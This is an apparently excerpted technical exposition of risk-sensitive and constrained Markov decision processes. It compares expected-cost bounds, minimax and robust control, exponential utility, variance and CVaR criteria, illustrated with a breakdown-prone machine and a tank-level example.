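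This differs from the remaining budget used for almost-sure bounds, where the controller subtracts each cost as it occurs. Piunovskiy also describes a version, developed with Mao, that keeps a single allowance but replaces the state with a probability distribution over states. The controller then chooses a whole randomised rule at each step. He thinks this method takes almost the same amount of computation as Chen and Blankenship's, or perhaps slightly more.

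Carpentier and colleagues track an allowance for the total cost of the whole run. The allowance may rise or fall at each step, but its average change must be zero, and the total cost must not exceed the final allowance in any run. Since the expected final allowance equals the initial one, the expected cost stays within the original bound. Under the fair-coin plan, the machine's allowance starts at 0.15 breakdowns and falls to 0.05 after a clean first shift or rises to 1.05 after a breakdown. The average is still 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1.05 = 0.15.

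One test of the method used a dam that sells electricity over 12 periods and must end with at least 10 units of water with probability 0.9. A plan based on a fixed Lagrange multiplier met this requirement when the dam started with 10 units. On some dry runs, it released as much water as possible rather than saving it to reach the final level. When the same plan was reused from the fourth period with only 5 units in the dam, it reached the final level in 83.3% of simulated runs. A fixed multiplier keeps the penalty for failure constant, but the resulting probability of failure depends on the starting point. The plan with an allowance specifies a decision for every combination of volume and allowance. Starting from the same 5 units with a requirement of 0.9, it succeeded in 90.2% of runs and earned 87.7, compared with 92.0 for the fixed-multiplier plan.

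Budgeted MDPs, which Boutilier and Lu introduced in 2016, use a similar idea so that people can change the limit while the system is running. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019), the policy takes the current budget as an input and chooses the next budget along with the action. The next budget is the same whichever state follows, so it cannot differ between a clean shift and a breakdown. The corresponding Bellman operator is not a contraction when there are at least two actions, so applying it repeatedly may fail to converge. It did converge in the paper's experiments on spoken dialogue and driving.

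*A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) extends the approach to bounds on risk, with a planned sequence of "risk-to-go" thresholds. The main drawback is computation. Misra and colleagues point out that the controller must work out which thresholds are feasible at every step, and that this requires more computation as states, actions and constraints are added.

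### A different starting point

The same difficulty arises before the first step if the process does not start where the designer expected. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies how the optimum depends on the starting probabilities μ. Runs that stay below the bound from one starting state can offset runs that exceed it from another, so the best expected cost for a mixture of states is never higher than the average of the best costs when each state has to meet the bound alone. A policy that depends on the starting state can meet the bound from each one, but finding it requires solving a separate problem for every state.

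They also give a quick test of whether a new solution is worth computing. The dual of the linear programme has a value W(s) for each state and a price λ for the bound d. The starting probabilities appear only in the dual's objective, so the old dual solution remains feasible when they change to μ′. In terms of costs, no policy within the bound can then have an expected cost below

Σ μ′(s) W(s) − λd.

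If the existing policy still meets the bound and its expected cost is close to the estimated optimum, solving again would gain little. In 100 randomly generated models, the median error of the estimate was about 0.3% of the true optimum, even for the starting distributions furthest from the original.

The second test was a pendulum with limits on energy use and time spent under water. A policy designed for starts near the upright position was within the limits and close to optimal for 33 of 100 random starting distributions. The quick test confirmed 26 of these. For the policies compared, the quick test took 0.03 seconds, while solving the problem again for all 100 distributions took about 16 minutes. A policy designed for a uniform start passed for 51. When the first policy failed, it was usually because it used too much energy away from the upright position. It rarely reached those states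 from its intended start, so energy used there hardly affected the average.

### When to replan

An outcome that the plan already covers, such as a clean first shift under the 0.15 plan, is not a reason to change it. Replanning makes sense when the problem itself has changed, for example because the machine breaks more often than in the model, the manager sets a new limit, or the process starts from an unexpected state. If the original limit still applies, the new plan should begin with the allowance that the old plan left for the current state. For the fair-coin plan, this allowance is 0.05 for the second shift, whether or not the machine broke in the first.

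Sticking to the plan is easiest to defend when the limit covers many runs, as with a large fleet of rovers. If the operators of a single rover would refuse to send it into a tunnel that is probably rocky, they need a limit that applies after every sensor reading. They should set that limit before the rover leaves, because adopting one partway through earned less in the simplified cave.

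## Minimising the worst case

A limit on expected damage after every sensor reading still bounds an average. The rover may enter a tunnel that is probably clear, hit rocks and do twice the permitted damage. Minimax control ignores averages and judges a policy π by its worst possible run:

J(π) = the largest value of c₁ + βc₂ + β²c₃ + … over all runs that have non-zero probability under π.

Coraluppi and Marcus (1998), in *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes*, use this definition and point out that the only thing that matters about a run's probability is whether it is zero. In a process that never ends, any particular sequence of clean shifts and breakdowns may have probability zero, so a run counts as possible if each of its finite beginnings has non-zero probability.

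### Replacing the average with a maximum

Let W(s) be the smallest worst-case total that any policy can guarantee from state s. It satisfies

W(s) = minₐ max [ c(s, a, s′) + β W(s′) ]

where the maximum is over the transitions that action a can cause. This is the Bellman equation with the weighted average over next states replaced by a maximum. After a move to s′, the worst total is the cost of the move plus β times the worst total from s′. The controller observes s′ before acting again, so it can minimise the worst total separately for each next state. Past costs add the same amount to every possible continuation, so they never change which action is best, and the policy needs no memory. It doesn't need a coin either, because the worst run under a randomised policy is the worst run under any of the actions the coin might select.

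In the last shift of the two-shift machine, running fast can cost 10 and running slow costs 3, so W = 3. With two shifts left, fast can cost 10 + 3 = 13 and slow costs 3 + 3 = 6. The minimax policy is therefore to run slow in both shifts, for a total of 6. If the machine runs forever with β = 0.9, "always slow" costs 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 and "always fast" can cost up to 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100.

This calculation does not use the probability of 0.1. If a fast shift broke the machine with probability one in a billion, the answer would still be "always slow", at a cost of 6, although "always fast" would have an expected cost of only 0.00000002. If the probability were exactly zero, the answer would switch to "always fast" and the minimax cost would jump from 6 to 0, whereas an expected cost changes gradually as the probability approaches zero.

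### Disturbances known only by their range

Control engineers first used the minimax criterion for systems modelled without probabilities. *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* (2023) traces the idea to Hans Witsenhausen's 1966 doctoral thesis. *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971) assumes only that each disturbance lies in a known bounded set. The controller must bring the system into a target set at a fixed time, whatever the disturbances are.

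Reaching a target set despite disturbances can be treated as a game between the controller and "Nature". Nature picks the starting state, the controller acts, Nature picks a disturbance, and so on, with each side knowing all earlier moves. The cost is 0 if the final state is in the target set and 1 otherwise, so the controller can guarantee reaching the target set exactly when the minimax cost is 0. The game can be solved by working backwards through sets of states instead of numbers.

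Suppose an operator can raise or lower the level of a tank by up to 2 units per step, and an uncontrolled inflow or leak then changes it by up to 1 unit either way. The final level must be between 4 and 8. To guarantee this, the operator has to bring the level to between 5 and 7 before the last disturbance, which is possible from any level between 3 and 9. One step earlier, the operator has to bring it to between 4 and 8, which is possible from any level between 2 and 10. If the disturbance could be as large as 3 units, the level before the last disturbance would have to be both at least 7 and at most 5, so no policy could guarantee the target.

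The same method can keep the level within limits at every step. At each stage of the backward calculation, the operator discards the levels that break that step's limits. Bertsekas and Rhodes call the resulting sequence of sets a tube. With exact measurements, a policy can keep the level within limits whatever the disturbances if and only if the level starts inside the tube. The sets can be hard to compute when there are many variables, so Bertsekas and Rhodes also give an algorithm that approximates them with ellipsoids.

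They recommended the approach when engineers know the range of a disturbance better than its distribution. They also recommended it when a tolerance must hold with certainty, for example when a chemical process has to stay out of a critical region or a spacecraft has to re-enter the atmosphere.

### Learning the worst case from experience

The minimax recursion requires a list of possible transitions. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that expected cost can be a treacherous criterion and introduced an algorithm, Q̂-learning, that finds minimax policies from experience. It adapts Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the expected discounted cost of taking each action in each state and acting optimally afterwards. Q-learning moves its estimate part of the way towards each new sample, so that the samples average out. Heger's algorithm keeps the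 largest sample. After action a in state s leads to cost c and state s′, the update is

Q̂(s, a) ← max { Q̂(s, a), c + β minₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′) }.

The estimates must start at or below the true worst-case values, because the update takes a maximum and so can never lower an estimate that starts too high. Zero is a safe choice when costs cannot be negative. The observed transition is one of the possible ones, so a sample computed from estimates no higher than the true values cannot exceed the true worst case. The estimates therefore rise towards the true values without exceeding them. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state, each possible transition eventually occurs and the estimates converge.

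Until a worst case occurs, a learner cannot tell from its data whether that outcome is possible. In the last shift of the machine example, the estimate for slow becomes 3 after one try. The estimate for fast stays at 0 until the first breakdown, when it rises to 10 and stays there. If the breakdown probability is 0.1, the chance of seeing no breakdown in 50 fast shifts is about 0.5%. If it is one in a billion, a learner that ran a million fast shifts would have only a 0.1% chance of seeing a breakdown. It would almost certainly still estimate 0 for fast and choose it, whereas the recursion applied to the true model chooses slow.

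The learner also has to experience the worst outcome at least once, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not in a chemical plant. A single false reading can make the estimate permanently too high. If a faulty sensor once reports a cost of 1,000 for a slow shift, no number of normal shifts will lower the estimate.

In large problems, the learner has to approximate the values. Earlier work studied how much this can increase the expected total cost, and *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) extended the study to the worst-case total. If an approximation is within ε of W in every state, choosing actions with it adds at most 2βε/(1 − β) to the worst-case total, which is 1.8 when β = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The argument is the same as for expected costs, because neither averaging nor taking a maximum can increase the largest error.

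### When the state is hidden

If the controller cannot observe the state directly, past costs matter again. Suppose the operator doesn't know whether a bearing cracked during the first shift. A crack costs 10, including a new bearing, but the bill arrives only at the end. In the second shift, the operator can run the machine normally, which adds 4 in damage if the bearing is cracked, or replace the bearing, which wastes 9 if it was sound.

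| Second shift | Total if cracked | Total if sound | Worst total | Worst cost still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run normally | 10 + 4 = 14 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Replace the bearing | 10 + 0 = 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

Replacing the bearing gives a lower worst total than running normally, because the cost of 9 would be wasted only in the case that has cost nothing so far. An operator who considered only future costs would run normally. The operator therefore needs to know both which states are possible and the largest cost that could already have built up in each one.

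Coraluppi and Marcus define a statistic that records this. For each state x, let m(x) be the largest accumulated cost of any run that ends in x and agrees with every action and observation so far. If no such run exists, m(x) is −∞. At the start, m(x) is 0 for each possible starting state and −∞ for the rest. After action a and observation y, the new value for a state x′ that could have produced y is

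m′(x′) = max [ m(x) + c(x, a) ]

where the maximum is over the states x from which a can lead to x′. If there are no such states, or if x′ could not have produced y, then m′(x′) = −∞. After the first shift in the example, m is 10 for "cracked" and 0 for "sound".

The statistic contains everything from the past that a minimax controller needs. At the end of the horizon, the worst total is the largest entry of m. Before that, the controller chooses the action that minimises the worst value over the observations that may follow:

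W(m) = minₐ max_y W(m′).

*Sufficiently informative functions and the minimax feedback control of uncertain dynamic systems* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1973) had already introduced the general idea of a summary that can replace the full history in minimax control. Such a summary lets the controller be split into an estimator, which updates the summary, and an actuator, which uses it to choose an action. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2023) calls m the maximum cost-to-come and distinguishes it from the conditional range, the set of states consistent with the past. The conditional range is enough when only the final cost counts.

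With a finite horizon, m can take only finitely many values, whereas the corresponding summary for expected cost, a probability distribution over the states, can take a continuum of values. From a given start, however, the number of values of m can multiply at each step by the number of actions times the number of observations. With two of each, there could be about a million values after 10 steps. Coraluppi and Marcus describe this growth as polynomial in the horizon, but their formula is exponential. Dave and colleagues develop smaller, approximate summaries for problems in which the worst single cost matters, and bound the resulting loss.

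### Whether a stationary policy is enough

Coraluppi and Marcus state that discounted minimax problems over an infinite horizon generally have no stationary optimal policy, even with finitely many states. This is not true if the controller observes the state. When the cost depends only on the present state x and the action u, the recursion is

W(x) = minᵤ [ c(x, u) + β max W(x′) ].

Like the Bellman equation, this recursion is a contraction, because taking a maximum cannot enlarge the difference between two guesses at W and discounting shrinks it. It therefore has exactly one solution. Choosing a minimising action in each state gives a stationary policy with worst-case cost W.

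No history-dependent policy does better, because whatever action u it takes in state x, some possible next state x′ makes c(x, u) + βW(x′) ≥ W(x). The argument is much the same as for expected cost. In a 1970s paper on monotone mappings, Bertsekas had already stated a more general theorem that covers minimax problems with non-negative costs. By this theorem, a stationary policy is optimal if the limit of the finite-horizon values satisfies the recursion and in every state some action attains the minimum.

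Coraluppi and Marcus make the same claim about the risk-sensitive criterion. It is correct there because discounting gradually weakens the effect of the risk parameter, which the minimax criterion does not have. They also propose a "generalized" minimax equation that does have a stationary solution, but when the state is observed, it is equivalent to the recursion above, with the discount factor multiplying the future value instead of the costs.

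The claim does hold in one sense when the state is hidden. The entries of m are costs already incurred, in units of the first step, while the costs still to come shrink by a factor of β at each step. The best action for a given m can therefore change over time. Suppose a crack has added 4 to the accumulated cost when the operator has to decide about the bearing. If the decision comes at the first step, the worst total is 4 + 4 = 8 for running normally and 9 for replacing the bearing, so running normally is better. If it comes seven steps later with the same m and β = 0.9, future costs have shrunk to 48% of their size. The worst totals are then about 5.9 for running normally and 4.3 for replacing the bearing, so replacing it is better.

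Dividing m by β at every step removes the dependence on time, because it expresses past costs in the units of the present step. Coraluppi and Marcus's infinite-horizon equation already includes this division. A policy that chooses a minimising action in that equation is optimal, and it is a fixed function of the rescaled statistic. When the state is observed, only one entry of m is finite. That entry adds the same amount to every action's cost, so the policy can depend on the state alone.

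The rescaled statistic can still take infinitely many values, so computing the policy may be impractical. Coraluppi and Marcus instead solve a finite-horizon problem and allow any fixed policy afterwards. With β = 0.9 and costs of at most 10 per step, 66 steps are enough to come within 0.1 of the optimum. But with two actions and two observations, the bound on the number of statistics after 66 steps exceeds 10³⁹.

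### The worst outcome and the worst model

Minimax control protects against bad luck. A robust MDP protects against a wrong model. Garud Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, set out the theory in 2005. The decision maker specifies a set P(s, a) of plausible transition probabilities for each state and action, and minimises the expected cost under the least favourable ones:

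V(s) = minₐ max Σ p(s′) [ c(s, a, s′) + β V(s′) ]

where the maximum is over the distributions p in P(s, a). The equation assumes that Nature can choose from each set separately, a condition called rectangularity. Without it, the recursion can be too pessimistic. For example, if two parts wear out at different rates but only one of them can be defective, separate sets would allow both to be defective at once.

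Suppose the operator knows only that a fast shift breaks the machine with probability between 0.05 and 0.2. The highest expected cost of a fast shift is then 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is less than 3, so the robust policy is "always fast". Its expected total is guaranteed to be at most 4 for any probability in this range, but a single run can still cost 20.

Robust control becomes minimax control when P(s, a) contains every distribution over the possible outcomes. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged, and the set includes the distribution that puts all the weight on that value. The maximum over distributions therefore equals the maximum over outcomes, which gives the minimax recursion. In the machine example, the set then includes a breakdown probability of 1, so a fast shift costs 10 and "always slow" is optimal, with a cost of 6. At the other extreme, a set with a single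 distribution gives the ordinary Bellman equation.

Robust control can use data to choose a point between these extremes. If the machine broke in 2 of 20 fast shifts, a 95% confidence interval for the probability of a breakdown is about 0.01 to 0.32. The highest expected cost of a fast shift is then 3.2, so the robust policy is to run slow. If it broke in 20 of 200, the interval narrows to about 0.06 to 0.15, and the robust policy is to run fast. The minimax policy is to run slow in both cases, and would be even after a million fast shifts with a single breakdown. Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that using uncertainty sets based on statistical likelihood adds little computation.

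### The price of caution

The usual complaint about minimax control is that it is too cautious. With a breakdown probability of 0.1, "always slow" costs 4 more on average than "always fast", which may be worth accepting to rule out a loss of 20. If the probability is one in a billion, the operator gives up 6 in output to prevent an expected 0.000000002 breakdowns, which is 3 billion in lost output for each breakdown prevented, when a breakdown costs 10.

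Dave and colleagues accept that minimax decisions are more conservative and perform worse on average. They defend the criterion because its guarantee applies to every run, and because a policy designed for assumed probabilities gets worse as the true frequencies depart from them. They mention cyber-security, water reservoirs and power systems as applications. The argument is especially strong for security, because an attacker who learns that the defender considers some attack unlikely has a reason to use it. Past frequencies are then a poor guide, but a list of the attacker's capabilities may still be accurate.

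Minimax control still depends on judging whether each probability is zero, and that judgement can be fragile. Suppose a slow shift could also break the machine, with probability one in a billion. The worst cost of a slow shift is then 3 + 10 = 13, while that of a fast shift is still 10. The minimax policy becomes "always fast", with a worst total of 20 instead of 26, although fast shifts break the machine 100 million times as often. Minimax control favours the cautious action only if that action rules out the disaster. In the tank example it does, because the operator's 2 units of control exceed the largest possible disturbance. If every action leaves some chance of the same disaster, the choice depends on the smaller costs added to it, even if one policy makes the disaster much less likely.

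## Criteria between the average and the worst case

Exponential cost, variance and conditional value at risk (CVaR) lie between expected cost and minimax control. All three use the probabilities but are more sensitive to bad runs than the average is. They differ in how well they suit backward recursion and in the actions they prescribe after a loss.

### Exponential cost

Howard and Matheson introduced the exponential criterion in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). They maximised rewards. For a total cost C and a risk parameter γ > 0, the criterion to minimise is

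J = (1/γ) log E[exp(γC)].

The exponential magnifies large totals before averaging, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of cost. If C is always the same number, J equals that number, so J is the certain cost that the decision maker finds just as bad as the random cost C. For γ = 0.1, one fast shift of the machine has an exponential cost of 10 × log(0.9 + 0.1e), or about 1.59, compared with a mean cost of 1.

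When γ is small, expanding the exponential and the logarithm gives

J ≈ E[C] + (γ/2) Var[C].

"Always fast" has a mean of 2 and a variance of 18 over two shifts. With γ = 0.01, the formula gives 2.09, which matches the exact value to two decimals. With γ = 0.1, it gives 2.9, but the exact value is 3.17 because the higher moments are no longer negligible.

When γ is large, the criterion approaches the worst case. Let M be the largest total that can occur, and p its probability. The average of exp(γC) is at least p exp(γM), from the worst runs alone, and at most exp(γM). Taking logarithms and dividing by γ gives

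M − log(1/p)/γ ≤ J ≤ M.

The gap vanishes as γ grows, so J tends to M. Coraluppi and Marcus prove this limit for finite horizons. The gap grows as the disaster gets rarer, but only in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p. If a fast shift broke the machine with probability one in a billion, the operator would still switch to slow, but at a γ of about 2.96 instead of 0.25.

The criterion can also be read as a form of robust control. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) describes this connection for a wider class of criteria. J is the maximum, over the probabilities Nature could choose, of the expected cost minus a penalty. The penalty is 1/γ times the relative entropy, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the original ones. For a fast shift, Nature's best choice raises the breakdown probability from 0.1 to about 0.23 when γ =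 0.1, and to about 0.58 when γ = 0.25.

Choosing γ is awkward. Its unit is one over the unit of cost, so a value chosen for costs in thousands of dollars is a thousand times too large when costs are in dollars. A designer could ask what guaranteed cost the operator would accept to avoid a 10% chance of losing 10. An answer of 3 implies a γ of about 0.25. But the same γ implies that the operator would accept a guaranteed cost of almost 91 to avoid a 10% chance of losing 100, which few people would do.

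### Raising the risk parameter

The criterion has a simple recursion:

V(s) = minₐ (1/γ) log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(γ[c(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]).

Under the exponential criterion, past costs do not affect which action is best, because a cost already incurred multiplies every possible value of exp(γC) by the same factor. Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel, in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming*, call this constant risk sensitivity, because the attitude to risk does not vary with the gains or losses so far. With a finite horizon, a Markov policy therefore always suffices, which makes the criterion easy to compute. It also means that an earlier breakdown is never a reason to slow down under this criterion.

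| γ | Always fast | Slow only after a breakdown | Always slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2 | 2.2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 3.17 | 3.52 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 6.005 | 6.003 | 6 |
| 1 | 15.4 | 10.7 | 6 |
| 10 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 6 |
| Very large | 20 | 13 | 6 |

The optimum jumps from "always fast" to "always slow" just below γ = 0.25. In each shift, whatever happened before, the operator compares the exponential cost of a fast shift with 3, the cost of a slow one, so whichever speed costs less is best in both shifts. The policy that slows only after a breakdown is optimal only at the single value of γ where the two speeds cost the same, and even there it only ties. Yet many operators would want that policy, because it rules out a second breakdown at little extra cost.

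A higher γ does not even guarantee a better worst case. Coraluppi and Marcus show this with a single choice among three actions, each with its own small cost followed by a random cost of 0, 1 or 2.

| Action | Possible totals (probability) | Expected | Worst | Exponential cost at γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 (0.5), 2 (0.5) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.050 |
| Second | 0.01 (0.01), 1.01 (0.98), 2.01 (0.01) | 1.01 | 2.01 | 1.011 |
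| Third | 1.02 (1) | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.020 |

The criterion picks the second action for every γ between about 0.02 and 0.93, although the first has both a lower expected cost and a lower worst case. As γ increases from zero, the worst total of the chosen action therefore rises from 2.00 to 2.01 before falling to 1.02. Coraluppi and Marcus conclude that exponential cost is a poor way to trade the average against the worst case. They propose the mixed criterion, which never picks a policy if another has both a lower expected cost and a lower worst case.

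A person who cares about how often bad outcomes happen could reasonably accept an extra cost of 0.01 to take the second action in the example. Its total cost is about 2 in one run out of a hundred, while the first action's is about 2 in every second run. The objection applies to a designer who cares only about the mean and the worst total and hopes to move between them by adjusting γ.

### Discounting weakens the caution

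With discounted costs, everything after the first step is multiplied by β. Halving a gamble's stakes has the same effect on the choice as halving γ, so the problem from the second step onwards is the original problem with risk parameter βγ. Writing V_γ for the lowest exponential cost with parameter γ, the recursion becomes

V_γ(s) = minₐ (1/γ) log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(γ[c(s, a, s′) + β V_{βγ}(s′)]).

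Kun-Jen Chung and Matthew Sobel derived equations of this kind in 1987. The parameter is βγ after one step, β²γ after two, and continues to shrink towards zero, so the best action in a given state can change with time.

Suppose the machine runs forever with β = 0.9 and γ = 1. The operator runs it slow while the current parameter is above 0.2498, which is for the first 14 shifts, and fast from the 15th shift on, although the machine has not changed. An operator who redid the calculation at the 15th shift, again with γ = 1, would plan another 14 slow shifts. The plan is therefore time-inconsistent, like the plans that follow from bounds on expected cost.

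Jaquette found in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976) that optimal policies need not be stationary. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz report that he also proved that in a finite model some optimal policy becomes stationary after a finite time. Hemmati and Schaefer (2026) still describe the discounted case as challenging. They note that most existing methods convert it into a risk-neutral problem with a continuous state and then approximate that problem, often without error bounds. They propose approximate forms of value iteration, linear programming and policy iteration that work on the original problem.

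The course notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs*, citing the mathematician Peter Whittle, warn that the right solution also depends on what the discounting stands for. Discounting and random stopping are equivalent for expected cost, but not for exponential cost. If the machine stops with probability 1 − β after each step, the costs keep their full size and γ does not fade, so a stationary policy is enough. But with β = 0.9, the exponential cost of "always slow" is infinite for any γ above about 0.035, because the exponential cost of a long run grows faster than its probability shrinks.

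Howard and Matheson avoided discounting. For processes that never end, they used policy iteration to find the stationary policy with the best exponential average per step. This average can depend on states that the process soon leaves for good. Suppose a process starts in a state that costs 10 per step. At each step it leaves that state permanently with probability 0.5, and it incurs no cost afterwards. Its ordinary long-run average is zero. With γ = 1, the exponential average is 10 − log 2, or about 9.3 per step, because the rare runs that stay in the first state for a long time dominate the expectation.

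### The Porteus and Eagle recursions

Evan Porteus and J. N. Eagle both proposed recursions in 1975 that keep γ fixed. When the cost depends only on the state and action, they are:

- Porteus: V(s) = minₐ { c(s, a) + (β/γ) log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(γV(s′)) }
- Eagle: V(s) = minₐ { c(s, a) + (1/γ) log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(γβV(s′)) }

Porteus applies the discount factor β outside the logarithm, while Eagle applies it inside the exponential. In both cases, the same V appears on both sides of the equation and β makes the right-hand side a contraction, so a stationary policy is optimal. Coraluppi and Marcus place both in a single family of recursions and show that value iteration and policy iteration solve the recursions in that family.

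These recursions differ from the original criterion in how they treat distant risks. Suppose a cost arises k steps from now and its size becomes known only in the last of those steps. The original criterion evaluates it with parameter βᵏγ, Eagle's recursion with βγ and Porteus's with γ. All three then multiply the result by βᵏ. For a 10% chance of losing 10 in 20 steps' time, with γ = 1 and β = 0.9, the equivalent certain costs before this multiplication are about 1.75, 7.44 and 7.70. Under Eagle's and Porteus's recursions, the operator stays as cautious about next month as about tomorrow and runs the endless machine slowly forever.

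Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use an example of Jaquette's, stated in rewards, to show that the policies differ. At every second step the decision maker chooses between a gamble worth 0 or 4 with equal probability and a safer one worth 1 with probability 0.9 or 5 with probability 0.1. With γ = 1 and β = 0.5, the optimal policy under the original criterion chooses the safer gamble once and the riskier one from then on, while the policy from Porteus's recursion chooses the safer one every time.

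The recursions gain stationarity but no longer minimise the expected value of any function of total cost, as Coraluppi and Marcus point out. Suppose an operator will receive a bill for 10 in two steps with probability 0.1, and can do nothing about it. If the operator learns whether the bill is coming only when it arrives, Porteus's recursion gives a value of about 6.24, again with γ = 1 and β = 0.9. If the operator learns one step earlier, the value is about 6.03. Under this recursion, it is therefore better to pay 0.1 now for the early news, even though the payment raises the total cost of every run by 0.1, changes nothing else, and so raises the expected value of every increasing function of total cost. Eagle's recursion has the same property, with values of 6.03 and 5.80.

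Some economists regard this as an advantage. People care about when they learn bad news, and Kreps and Porteus developed a theory of such preferences. Coraluppi and Marcus also mention decision theorists who hold that any sound theory of choice must lead to stationary policies. But for a factory with a limit on its losses, the total is what matters, and a policy from either recursion needs a separate check of how that total is distributed.

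### Variance

Minimising the mean plus a multiple of the variance looks simpler than using an exponential. For a fixed policy, it is. Let V(s) be the expected total cost from state s and M(s) the expected square of the total. Expanding the square of c + β × (later total) gives a second recursion,

M(s) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ c² + 2βcV(s′) + β²M(s′) ],

where a is the policy's action and c the cost of the transition, and the variance is M(s) − V(s)². Sobel gave formulae for the variance of a discounted total, according to *Variance Constrained MDP* (1987), which itself bounds the variance of a single transition's reward in the long run.

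Optimising the policy is much harder. The variance of a total is the average variance from the next state onwards plus the variance, across next states, of the expected totals. The second part depends on how the expected totals differ between states, so the best action in one state depends on what happens in states that the process did not enter. Defourny and colleagues explain that a backward recursion has to choose the action in a state before the probability of reaching that state is fixed, so it cannot handle a criterion under which the choice depends on that probability. They conclude that few criteria suit backward recursion, mainly the expectation and the exponential.

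Shie Mannor and John Tsitsiklis proved in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* that maximising expected reward under a variance bound is NP-hard in some cases. In a simple construction that shows why, a run has total cost K with probability 0.5. Otherwise the controller meets a list of numbers one by one, and either adds each to the total cost or skips it. The variance is zero only if the chosen numbers add up to K, and deciding whether some selection from a list has a given sum is a well-known NP-hard problem. If the costs are small whole numbers, the state can include the running total and the calculation stays manageable.

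Variance also recommends some strange behaviour. Here are four policies for the two-shift machine.

| Policy | Expected total | Variance | Worst total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Fast, then slow only after a breakdown | 2.2 | 21.06 | 13 |
| Fast, then slow only after a clean shift | 3.8 | 6.66 | 20 |
| One fast shift and one slow, planned in advance | 4 | 9 | 13 |

Slowing after a breakdown raises the variance because it adds a guaranteed 3 to runs whose totals are already far above the mean, while slowing after a clean shift lowers it because the lost output brings the good runs closer to the bad ones. The third policy is therefore better than the fourth on mean and variance alone, even though it loses output after a clean shift and still allows two breakdowns.

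### Conditional value at risk

CVaR measures only the bad end of the distribution. For a fraction α between 0 and 1, it is the average total cost over the worst α of runs. When α = 1 it equals the expected cost, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. For the machine, it gives:

| Policy | All runs | Worst third | Worst 10% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 2 | 6 | 11 | 20 |
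| Fast, then slow only after a breakdown | 2.2 | 6.6 | 13 | 13 |
| Fast, then slow only after a clean shift | 3.8 | 5.4 | 11 | 20 |
| Always slow | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Under "always fast", 1% of runs have two breakdowns. The worst 10% of runs therefore consist of that 1%, at a cost of 20, and another 9% at a cost of 10, so their average cost is 11. The ranking of the policies depends on α. Judged by average cost over the worst 10% of runs, slowing after a breakdown is worse than always running fast, but over the worst 1% it is much better.

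An equivalent definition shows how to compute the optimum:

CVaR = min over w of { w + E[max(C − w, 0)]/α }

The best w is a threshold that separates the worst runs from the rest. For a fixed w, the controller minimises the expected amount by which the total cost exceeds w. This is an ordinary expected cost, but the best action depends on how much of the threshold is left, so the state must include the accumulated cost and, with discounting, the current discount weight. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott solved the problem this way in 2011. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* uses the same kind of extended state for a large class of other criteria.

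For the worst third of outcomes, the best threshold is w = 3. After a clean first shift, the operator has 3 left before exceeding the threshold. Running slow causes no excess and running fast causes an expected excess of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, so the operator runs slow. After a breakdown, the total cost is already 10, and every further unit is excess. Running fast adds 1 on average and running slow adds 3, so the operator runs fast. The expected excess is 0.1 × (7 + 1) = 0.8, and CVaR is 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4.

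This is the same strange policy that variance favoured. Once a run has passed the threshold, CVaR is risk-neutral about the rest of it, so it gives no protection against a bad run becoming a terrible one. This is acceptable for some systems, but the operator of a machine whose second breakdown would ruin the factory needs the opposite.

*Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs* (Feinberg and Ding, 2022) shows that at least one optimal policy for CVaR never randomises. For each w, the quantity in the brackets is an average over runs, so its value for a mixture of policies is the weighted average of its values for those policies. The minimum over w therefore cannot be lower for the mixture than for the best policy in it.

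### A shortcut that fails

The accumulated cost can take a huge number of values, so researchers looked for a smaller state variable. A theorem of Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler seemed to supply one. The worst α of all runs consists of some fraction of the runs that pass through each next state. For a fixed policy, CVaR can therefore be computed backwards by choosing the fractions for the next states that make the result as bad as possible. In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues turned this into a method for finding the best policy. Its state contains the fraction, which lies between 0 and 1, instead of the accumulated cost. Many later papers adopted the method, including some on motion planning for automated vehicles.

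*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved that the method can give the wrong answer however finely one divides the range of fractions. Its counterexample has one decision and is restated here with costs equal to 100 minus the original rewards. The process starts in state A or state B with equal probability. State B costs 90. In state A, the controller chooses between a certain cost of 100 and a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The aim is to minimise the average cost of the worst half of runs.

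If the policy chooses the cost of 100 over the gamble, the worst half of runs all go through A and have an average cost of 100. With the gamble, 20% of all runs cost 150, and the rest of the worst half (30% of all runs) come from B at a cost of 90, so the average is 114. The best achievable value is therefore 100, but the method of Chow and colleagues returns 96.

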